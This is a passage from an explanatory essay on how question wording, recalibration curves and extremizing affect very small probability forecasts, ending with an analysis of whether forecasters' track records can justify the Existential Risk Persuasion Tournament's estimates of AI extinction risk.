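When Karger spoke in September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. A member of its staff expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since even a thousandfold drop would transform the estimates. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were substantially more accurate than the public on the tournament's short-term questions.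 That makes a smaller effect plausible, but measuring it would require asking both groups in both formats.

Small probabilities from skilled forecasters do carry some information. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that rounding forecasts reduced their accuracy most when the probabilities were very small. His example is the difference between 5 and 2 percent, both far larger than one in a million.

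### Why a larger crowd doesn't help

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person. A wording that pushes everyone in the same direction causes an error that they share. Measure each answer in powers of ten, and suppose it equals the truth plus a shared error b plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent answers then has an expected squared error of

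b² + σ²/n.

If b and σ are both 1, meaning a factor of ten, this is 2 for one person, 1.01 for 100 people and 1.0001 for 10,000. The larger crowd will agree closely with another crowd that answers the same question, but both will still be wrong by a factor of about ten. Medians have the same weakness. The median of 912 responses can be quite stable within one format and still differ by a factor of 750,000 from the median in another.

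Dividing outcomes differently can change probabilities even when people have money at stake. Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) ran experimental prediction markets on basketball and World Cup results and divided the possible outcomes differently for different traders. Prices moved towards being equal across the listed outcomes. Along with the fees and minimum prices described earlier, this could contribute to the overpricing of unlikely events in other markets.

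Dividing respondents among several wordings is more useful than adding respondents to one, because it shows how large an error the respondents to a single wording might share. But when the results are so far apart, the choice of how to average them is arbitrary. The ordinary average of 5 percent and 1 in 15 million is 2.5 percent, while the average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 17,000.

### Better ways to ask

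The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people treat very small probabilities as zero in most situations, but give an unlikely event too much weight when someone asks them to think about it. So asking about an event can turn an underestimate of its probability into an overestimate.

One remedy is to ask for comparisons with known risks. Karger tried this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, with the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and said 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples don't always push answers down. She could reason from it because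 she knew roughly how lightning and stings compare. Few people know how human extinction compares with lightning, so their answers about extinction are more likely to follow whatever examples they see. Researchers can check for this by giving different people different examples.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on the institute's plans, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. Respondents would choose a band, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow their answer within it. This prevents people from treating everything below 1 percent as the same. But the bands are also a list of options, so partition dependence should pull uncertain respondents towards the middle of the list. If the list runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, the middle is around 1 in 3,000. Extending it to 1 in a billion would move the middle to 1 in 100,000. Researchers could measure this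 effect too by varying the range.

Pinsent also proposed consistency checks. If a respondent puts extinction from any biological cause at 1 percent and from natural pandemics at 0.8 percent, the researcher can ask whether the respondent really thinks natural pandemics make up 80 percent of the biological risk. Other checks follow from the rules of probability. An event can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive causes can't add up to more than the total. Such checks catch careless answers and some effects of unpacking, but they can't detect that someone is a thousand times too high on every question, because dividing all small probabilities by a thousand leaves their ratios unchanged.

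For measured quantities, a researcher can fix the probability and ask for the value, which avoids dividing the scale into options. Instead of giving probabilities for five ranges of flood damage, a respondent names the amount of damage that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded. To learn which causes people think of, a researcher can ask without giving a list. Rethink Priorities did this when it asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down three things most likely to cause human extinction. This method avoids suggesting causes, but it produces no probabilities.

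These methods are of little use unless they make answers more accurate, and the institute planned to test this in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. For example, a researcher could save a simulation partway through, run it forward a million times and find that a disaster happens in 100 of those runs. Forecasters who see only the saved state would then estimate the disaster's probability, and the researcher would compare each estimate with 1 in 10,000. Because this doesn't require the usual tens of thousands of outcomes, a few dozen such questions could show which way of asking works best.

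Accident statistics allow a similar test. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events with low and middling probabilities. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking produced more accurate small probabilities than others, but Karger was unsure whether the result would hold up. It was also unclear whether people did better by thinking hard or by giving their first guess.

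A method that works for lightning deaths, which have a base rate, may fail for human extinction, which has none. Karger suggests moving from one to the other in stages. A forecaster could estimate the yearly risk of death by lightning now, then the same risk in 50 years, when changes in technology will have made today's figures a less reliable guide.

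## Can calibration measured in the middle range be extended to small probabilities?

Karger's stages start from risks with a known frequency and move towards risks without one. Another method is to extrapolate from a forecaster's own record. Suppose that, across hundreds of resolved questions, events the forecaster gave a 10 percent chance happened 15 percent of the time. A researcher could fit a curve to that record and extend it to estimate how often events happen when the same forecaster gives them a 0.1 percent chance.

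Adjusting forecasts with a curve fitted to past results is called recalibration. The most common curve is a straight line in log odds. If s is the stated probability and t is how often such events really happen,

ln(t/(1 − t)) = a + b ln(s/(1 − s)).

A slope b below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. The intercept a multiplies the odds by eᵃ at every level. To fit the line, an analyst chooses the a and b that give the adjusted forecasts the best total logarithmic score. As with the logarithmic score, the analyst first has to replace any forecasts of exactly zero, and the choice of replacement can change the slope.

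In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu (2022) trace the version with a = 0 to a formula Karmarkar published in 1978. Machine-learning researchers call the method Platt scaling, after John Platt, who used a similar curve in 1999 to turn a classifier's outputs into probabilities.

When s is small, t is close to eᵃsᵇ, so a modest slope error in the middle becomes a large one in the tail. With a = 0:

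| Stated | Meaning if b = 0.8 | Meaning if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 27% |
| 10% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.025% |
| One in a million | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 16 million |

### Pushing a crowd away from 50 percent

Researchers often use the line with a slope above 1 to push a crowd's average forecast towards 0 or 100 percent, which they call extremizing. One reason to do this, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Jonathan Baron and colleagues, 2014), is that the scale stops at 0 and 100 percent, so random errors pull an average towards the middle. If two people say 0.1 and 10 percent, their average is about 5 percent, but the midpoint of their log odds corresponds to about 1 percent.

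The other reason is that each forecaster allows for information they lack, even though the crowd as a whole may have it. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each have separate evidence that makes the odds 4 to 1 against. Each says 20 percent. Their combined evidence makes the odds 16 to 1 against, or 5.9 percent. Multiplying the log odds of their shared answer by a slope of 2 gives the same result.

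Extremizing has worked well on geopolitical questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used a one-parameter formula that beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts, on data from over 1,300 experts and 69 events. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) chose a much stronger adjustment, 3 to 4, for a panel of more than 2,000 forecasters. A strength of 3 turns a crowd average of 1 percent into about one in a million, and a strength of 4 turns it into about one in 100 million. Ungar and colleagues warned that their setting might not suit other problems, and that there may be no reason to adjust the forecast if everyone gives the same one.

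The right amount of extremizing varies even on ordinary questions. Han and Budescu report that Baron's group found experts needed less extremizing than other people, and that another analysis found some cases needing a slope below 1. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar show that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt.

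The direction in which extremizing moves a forecast matters even more for rare events. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremizing more precisely as moving a forecast away from a prior probability, which need not be 50 percent. Suppose the base rate is 1 percent, and two forecasters each have separate evidence that triples the odds. Each forecasts 2.9 percent, and the correct combined forecast is 8.3 percent. Extremizing away from 50 percent with a slope of √3 (about 1.73) lowers their forecast to 0.23 percent, while extremizing away from the base rate by the same factor raises it to 6.3 percent.

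*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared the two methods on 899 Metaculus questions, of which 36 percent resolved "yes". Pushing away from 36 percent gave an average Brier score of 0.106, against 0.111 for pushing away from 50 percent. Sevilla calculated the 36 percent from the same questions, which makes the first method look slightly better than it is. The factor of √3 comes from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. Neyman explained in a comment that it gives the best worst-case result under certain assumptions about what the forecasters know. According to Sevilla, Neyman thinks that in practice the factor should come from data.

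When a question has several options, the fixed point also depends on how many there are. Han and Budescu's method for C options pushes each option's probability away from 1/C. With a slope of 2, a probability of 1 percent falls to 0.01 percent if there are two options and to 0.08 percent if there are nine. The number of options already influences people's answers, and it can influence the correction too.

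### A small error in the slope

Suppose an analyst estimates a slope of 1 with a 95 percent margin of ±0.2. A change of 0.2 in the slope multiplies or divides the odds by

(s/(1 − s))^0.2,

which is a factor of about 1.6 each way at 10 percent, 2.5 at 1 percent, 4 at 0.1 percent and 16 at one in a million. A stated 0.1 percent could then mean anything from 0.025 to 0.4 percent.

Getting the margin down to ±0.2 takes about 540 independent forecasts spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent. Estimating how often events forecast at 0.1 percent happen, to within a factor of 1.5, would take about 6,300 such forecasts, and about 25,000 for events forecast at one in a million. Counting events directly to the same precision would take about 23,000 forecasts of 0.1 percent, or 23 million forecasts of one in a million. Extrapolation needs far fewer forecasts, but these margins hold only if the line stays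 straight down to the probabilities being estimated.

### One blunder in a hundred

Consider a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated except for occasional blunders, such as misreading the question or missing an important news story. Suppose 1 percent of forecasts are blunders, and that after a blunder the event happens half the time, whatever the forecaster said. Then

t = 0.99s + 0.005.

| Stated | How often it happens | Line fitted from 10 to 90% |
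|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.011% |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.986, close to the 1 of perfect calibration, but events to which this forecaster assigns a 0.01 percent chance happen about 0.5 percent of the time, some 45 times as often as the line predicts. Even with 100,000 forecasts between 10 and 90 percent, the analyst would have only about an even chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1. A thousand forecasts of 0.01 percent would reveal the problem much faster, because about five of the events would happen instead of the expected 0.1.

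The lowest frequency this forecaster can achieve is the share of blunders multiplied by how often events happen after one. Assuming that events follow half of all blunders is harsh when the events are rare. If someone misreads a question about a coup in a quiet country, the chance of a coup is still far below 50 percent. If events follow only 1 percent of blunders, those given a 0.01 percent chance happen 0.02 percent of the time. The analyst can't tell from the mid-range record which assumption is right for small forecasts. The same difficulty arose with flawed safety arguments, where the result depended on the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

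Extrapolating from the middle range can fail, as it does for the tournament volunteers studied by Moore and colleagues. Outcomes they gave a 5 percent chance happened twice as often as that. A line on the log-odds scale through that result and 50 percent predicts that outcomes they gave a 0.1 percent chance would happen about 0.6 percent of the time. But roughly 16 percent of the outcomes they called impossible happened.

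### Curves that agree until the tail

An analyst could replace the straight line with another curve. Economists and psychologists have proposed several to describe how people weigh probabilities when they choose between gambles. A well-known one, from the economist Drazen Prelec, has the form

t = exp(−δ(−ln s)^γ).

It describes choices rather than forecasting errors, but forecasting errors could plausibly follow the same shape. The next table compares it with a line of slope 0.8 and a blunder model. All three pass through the same points at 10 and 50 percent, which requires a blunder rate of about 12 percent in the blunder model.

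| Stated | Straight line | Prelec's curve | Blunder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.77% | 6.0% |
| One in a million | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 17 |

Between 10 and 90 percent, the three curves never differ by more than 2 percentage points. The gap in this range is widest near 87 percent, where it would take about 2,000 forecasts at that level to distinguish the line from Prelec's curve. But at one in a million, the highest value is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

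Beta calibration is a more flexible method that gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

ln(t/(1 − t)) = c + a ln s − b ln(1 − s).

Only a and c matter near zero, so the analyst no longer has to assume that errors there mirror errors near 100 percent. Dropping that assumption makes the estimates far less certain. At 0.1 percent, the same 540 forecasts that gave a margin of error of a factor of 4 each way give a factor of nearly 90 with beta calibration. The wider margin is more realistic, but it still depends on the formula holding below 10 percent.

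Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the calibration curve except that frequencies don't fall as forecasts rise. It fits a series of flat steps to the record, which gives no basis for extrapolating below the lowest forecast. If that forecast was 10 percent and such events happened 12 percent of the time, the usual software will also adjust forecasts of 0.1 percent and one in a million to 12 percent. If no events in the lowest group happened, it will adjust both forecasts to zero.

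### Recalibrating AI forecasters

People who build AI forecasters use these methods routinely, and some have tested whether a curve fitted to one set of questions works on another. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research a question separately and a supervisor then reconciles their answers. The last step multiplies the log odds by √3, because language models tend to hedge towards 50 percent. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model estimated a 98 percent chance that a swimming record would stand, then lowered it to 97 percent to allow for unknowns. If a model always added one percentage point to the probability of an unlikely outcome, a forecast of 1 percent would double, but a forecast of 0.1 percent would become 11 times as high, and no straight-line correction in log odds could undo that pattern.

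The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench. In the last column, Alur and colleagues fitted the curve to a different benchmark.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Without correction the Brier score was 0.1140, so Platt scaling kept about half of its benefit when it was fitted on other questions, and isotonic regression kept about a seventh. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20 to 40 percent and 60 to 80 percent. The same Platt scaling turns 1 percent into 1 in 2,900 and 0.1 percent into 1 in 157,000, but such changes hardly affect the Brier score, so the test can't show whether they were justified.

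A slope that corrects underconfidence in one system can make another overconfident. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same slope of √3 to a forecaster built on a later model, GPT-5.1, and the forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

A correction curve can also make calibration worse when it is applied to questions from a different source. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, fitted curves to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and then tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. For forecasts by the model Qwen3-32B, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 9.7 percentage points before correction. It rose to 14.8 points with Platt scaling and 14.1 with isotonic regression, although both methods had reduced the gap on new questions from the original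 platforms. A small language model given each question along with the forecast reduced the gap on Kalshi to 5.9 points.

Dai and colleagues' version of Platt scaling also shows how much the choice of formula matters in the tail. It uses the stated probability itself instead of its log odds:

ln(t/(1 − t)) = A·s + B.

If this curve leaves forecasts of 10 and 90 percent unchanged, it raises a forecast of zero to 6 percent. The log-odds version would leave all three forecasts unchanged.

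One compromise is to let the curve differ between sources. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses one slope for all nine of ForecastBench's sources but gives each its own intercept, with a penalty that keeps the intercepts from differing too much. If events from one source happen at half the stated odds, the correction also halves that source's forecasts of 0.1 percent, whether or not they have the same error. The paper cautions that its calibration results may be optimistic, because other forecasts of the same question could remain in the data used to fit the curve.

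None of these tests scores forecasts of small probabilities separately, so they show how well recalibration transfers between sets of ordinary questions, not how well it transfers from ordinary questions to rare events.

### Capping

Many builders also cap their systems' forecasts, for example by never letting them go below 1 percent. Capping does the opposite of extremizing, but under the blunder model someone might want both. A system that hedges needs its mid-range forecasts pushed towards 0 or 100 percent, but if it also sometimes misreads a question, its most extreme forecasts are too extreme.

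Suppose a system forecasts 0.01 percent, but blunders raise the true frequency to 0.51 percent. Compared with forecasting the true frequency, leaving the forecast alone adds 0.015 to the expected logarithmic penalty, while a cap that raises the forecast to 1 percent adds only 0.0015. If the system makes no blunders and 0.01 percent is correct, the cap adds 0.0095. With these figures, the cap lowers the expected penalty if there is more than about a 40 percent chance that the system makes such blunders.

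A cap hides the smallest probabilities, as the floor on Metaculus does, so anyone who wants to check them later needs to keep the uncapped forecasts too.

### When extrapolation is justified

Extrapolation is reasonable when people understand the mechanism that produces the events. For example, the chance that the top four cards of a well-shuffled deck are all aces is 1 in 270,725. This number follows from the assumption that every order of the cards is equally likely. People can test the shuffling on ordinary hands, so they don't need to deal millions of hands to trust the number, though it will be wrong if the dealer sometimes forgets to shuffle.

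Extreme value theory provides a similar justification for measured quantities such as river levels. For a very broad class of distributions, the amount by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a known family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. If X exceeds the threshold u, the chance that it does so by more than x is about

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a fat tail, a negative ξ means that the quantity has an upper limit, and as ξ approaches zero the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

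Suppose a river rises above 3 metres in 10 percent of years, and σ is half a metre. If ξ is zero, the chance of a flood above 6.45 metres is 0.01 percent a year. If ξ is 0.2, the chance is 0.13 percent, and if ξ is −0.2, such a flood is impossible. The theory narrows the choice of curves, but hydrologists still need long records, or data from many similar rivers, to estimate ξ. They must also assume that the river will keep behaving as it did when they collected the data.

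A scaling law that has passed tests can also support extrapolation. The Gutenberg-Richter law has described earthquake frequencies in many regions over several units of magnitude, which is a good reason to extend it by one more unit, but not beyond the largest earthquake a fault can produce.

No comparable theorem applies to forecasters' errors. Someone may reach 30 percent by weighing the news and 0.1 percent by looking up a base rate, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. An analyst can still test a curve by fitting it to forecasts above 5 percent, then checking how well it predicts the number of the forecaster's 1 percent events that happen. In 1,000 independent cases, perfect calibration predicts 10 events, the line with a slope of 0.8 predicts 25, Prelec's curve 32 and the blunder model 68. A thousand cases are enough to rule out some of these candidates, but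 distinguishing the line from Prelec's curve would take about 6,000. If neither can be ruled out, their predictions still differ by a factor of two at 0.1 percent and by a factor of ten at one in a million.

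## Can a record on everyday questions vouch for a small estimate of AI extinction risk?

Few estimates depend on extrapolation as heavily as those of AI extinction risk. The best-known ones come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 0.38 percent among its superforecasters and 3 percent among its AI experts. Nobody can score either estimate yet, so people who trust one of them often point to the forecasters' records on questions with known answers.

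### The tournament and its estimates

The XPT had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts. Another of the institute's summaries reverses the two numbers, but the tournament's report lists the 80 experts by field, including 32 in AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants forecast alone, then debated online, first in separate groups of superforecasters and experts and later in mixed groups, before forecasting again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially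 change either side's views.

The table shows the median probability that AI will cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The groups disagree most about the risk of extinction by 2030, but humanity's survival until then would barely help anyone choose between them. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.9999 percent and the experts gave it 99.98 percent, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.0002 to 1.

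Answers varied widely around both medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 percent or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, and a quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the institute's chart. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 7 of 163 participants had entered exactly zero, 6 of them superforecasters. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low". With the zeros excluded and Grilo's annual figures converted to the whole period, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

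Who joined the tournament and who stayed also affects the medians. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which focuses heavily on existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3 percent median therefore comes from a fairly unusual group of AI experts.

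Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

### Thirty-eight answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' accuracy on the 38 shorter-range questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

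Individual participants were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on questions about AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

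| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models. If together they were only as informative as one typical question, the odds would be about 3 to 1.

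The experts' worse forecasts on climate technology offset this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

The institute also checked whether people who did better on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and a noisy measure shrinks any correlation. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as

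0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15,

which is about the margin of error for 169 people. Skilled forecasters may therefore lean slightly towards higher or lower estimates without the XPT having revealed it. In either case, the data give nobody a reason to prefer 0.38 percent to 3 percent.

### Being wrong about progress

AI has continued to surprise forecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, although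 nobody has formally validated the result yet. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially fast takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent.

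It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters must also be too low on extinction. Write A for the arrival of AI that can replace human labour, and X for extinction caused by AI. Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A).

Surprises about progress mainly concern P(A). After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if such AI arrived by 2070. The median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among some two dozen AI experts. So if everyone became certain that this AI would arrive by 2070, the gap between the two groups would narrow only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the gap comes from different expectations about what would happen after the AI arrived.

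The pace of progress still matters to P(X | A), because there is less time to prepare if advanced AI arrives earlier. Someone who has been badly wrong about AI's abilities might also reasonably doubt their view of its dangers. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output and employment by now, so people can misjudge AI's abilities and still predict its effects on the world correctly. Similarly, predicting the pace of progress well does not show that company leaders understand the danger.

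### Four things a track record has to do

Anyone who accepts an estimate of extinction risk because of the forecaster's record needs all of the following to be true.

1. The record is large enough to show who is skilled.
2. Skill on other subjects carries over to AI.
3. Skill on questions that resolve within a few years carries over to 2100.
4. Skill with probabilities between 10 and 90 percent carries over to probabilities of 1 percent or less.

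Superforecasters earned their title over hundreds of geopolitical questions, which is enough to show that they are better than most people at such questions. But here they need to be compared with AI experts, and 38 questions were not enough to show which group was more accurate.

Whether skill carries over to AI is doubtful, since superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent. However, extinction would probably involve governments and armies trying to stop an AI system, and superforecasters may be better than computer scientists at judging how governments behave. Nobody has tested them on anything closely resembling that situation.

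There is little evidence about long horizons. In the 25-year forecasts described earlier, even the direction of the error depended on the subject. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. A sincere belief that the danger begins only once AI far surpasses humans would also explain the pattern.

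The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of olympiad gold, and it happened. This is the closest the AI results come to a test of small probabilities, and it counts against the superforecasters, but one event proves little, particularly when we pick it out because it happened. The tournament volunteers discussed earlier provide better evidence. They were fairly well calibrated in the middle of the scale but not on the outcomes they ruled out.

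Some of these four conditions are weaker than others. A good record on ordinary questions about AI would partly meet the first two but leave the other two unmet. Such records are now accumulating quickly.

### Two forecasters a hundredfold apart

Suppose Ana puts the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and Ben puts it at 0.03 percent. They have also answered 500 ordinary questions and given the same probability every time. To see which of them the record favours, we divide the probability that Ben gave to each outcome by the probability that Ana gave it, and multiply the results:

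1 × 1 × 1 × … = 1.

The record leaves the odds between them exactly where they were, whether it is excellent or terrible.

Now let them differ slightly. On 200 questions the true chance is 33 percent, which is what Ben says, while Ana says 30 percent. On average, each question adds

0.33 ln(0.33/0.30) + 0.67 ln(0.67/0.70) ≈ 0.0021

to the logarithm of the odds. After 200 questions the typical odds are e^0.42, or about 1.5 to 1, that Ben's forecasts are the better ones. If we thought the two equally good to begin with, we should now be 60 percent sure that Ben is better at ordinary questions.

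That still has to carry over to extinction. Say there is a 60 percent chance that whoever is better at ordinary questions is also the one who is right about extinction. The probability that Ben is right is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent.

Someone who was undecided between the two estimates would have averaged them to get 1.52 percent. After studying 200 questions, they should lower that to 1.46 percent. Even if they were certain that Ben is the better forecaster on ordinary questions, their estimate would fall only to about 1.2 percent, because the two kinds of skill are weakly linked. A reader who believes the link is much stronger will get a bigger change, but the record on ordinary questions can't show that the link is stronger.

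Waiting doesn't help much either. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, the odds in Ben's favour are

(1 − 0.0003)/(1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03 to 1.

Extinction would favour Ana by 100 to 1, but there would be nobody left to do the sum.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, a reliable theory, or the judgement of someone with a good record. Asteroid estimates can use the first two, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That leaves judgement, but they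 argue that hardly anybody would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is political. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens some people and companies, and owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject. Even a skilled forecaster's guess does not provide one. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They prefer forecasts of nearer milestones, and policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

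Their claim that nobody could detect an inflated small probability goes too far, as the earlier calculation with two imaginary forecasters showed. They are right, though, that no suitable set of questions resembles human extinction. Their advice that if we trust anyone, it should be superforecasters rather than AI experts looks weaker now that the two groups have tied on the 38 questions.

Molly Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before moving to Metaculus, defended the estimates in reply. Hickman argues that people who call a risk "negligible" are already forecasting, and that a number makes their meaning clearer. Changes in a forecast are also informative. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 percent chance. The forecast had reached 70 percent two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident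 articles on both sides. This example shows that forecasting can be useful, but the probabilities were mid-range and the outcome was known within weeks.

In one of Hickman's examples, probabilities show where two people disagree about AI. The first puts the existential risk at one in a million and gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. The second puts the risk at 10 percent, thinks the attack is 80 percent likely, and would raise the risk estimate only to 10.2 percent if it happened.

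They also show that the first person is inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

ten times the total risk this person claims to believe in. Either the starting estimate is too low or the planned reaction is too strong. Hickman doesn't remark on this, but it supports the case for writing numbers down, because nobody could have found the mistake in the words "very unlikely". It is a check on consistency, and an estimate can pass it and still be far from the truth.

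A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection. If nobody can say how large the risk is, Narayanan and Kapoor can't say confidently, as they do, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary or would probably increase the risk. And if good policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should presumably also help when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, where they explain that they leave out reasons the risk might be underestimated because, in their view, whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate. That is a defensible rule about the burden of proof, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is, and a government that follows it is still relying on the probability being low.

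Whether the 3 percent or the 0.38 percent estimate is right matters more for some decisions than others. Under the rule of acting when p > C/L, where p is the probability of the loss, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the size of the loss, a precaution that fully removed the risk would be worthwhile at 3 percent if the loss were more than 33 times the cost, and at 0.38 percent if it were more than 263 times the cost. Governments could agree on any such precaution that meets the 263-times threshold without deciding which estimate is right. Real precautions remove only part of the risk, so governments need to know how much a given measure would reduce it.

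The XPT estimates don't provide that. One argument participants gave for a low estimate was that governments would regulate AI successfully. If a government did nothing because the estimate was low, that argument would no longer support it. Another reader of the essay made a similar point about asteroids: the risk would be near zero if we were sure to deflect any that approached, but only while we kept watching for them.

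### Rewarding people for predicting one another

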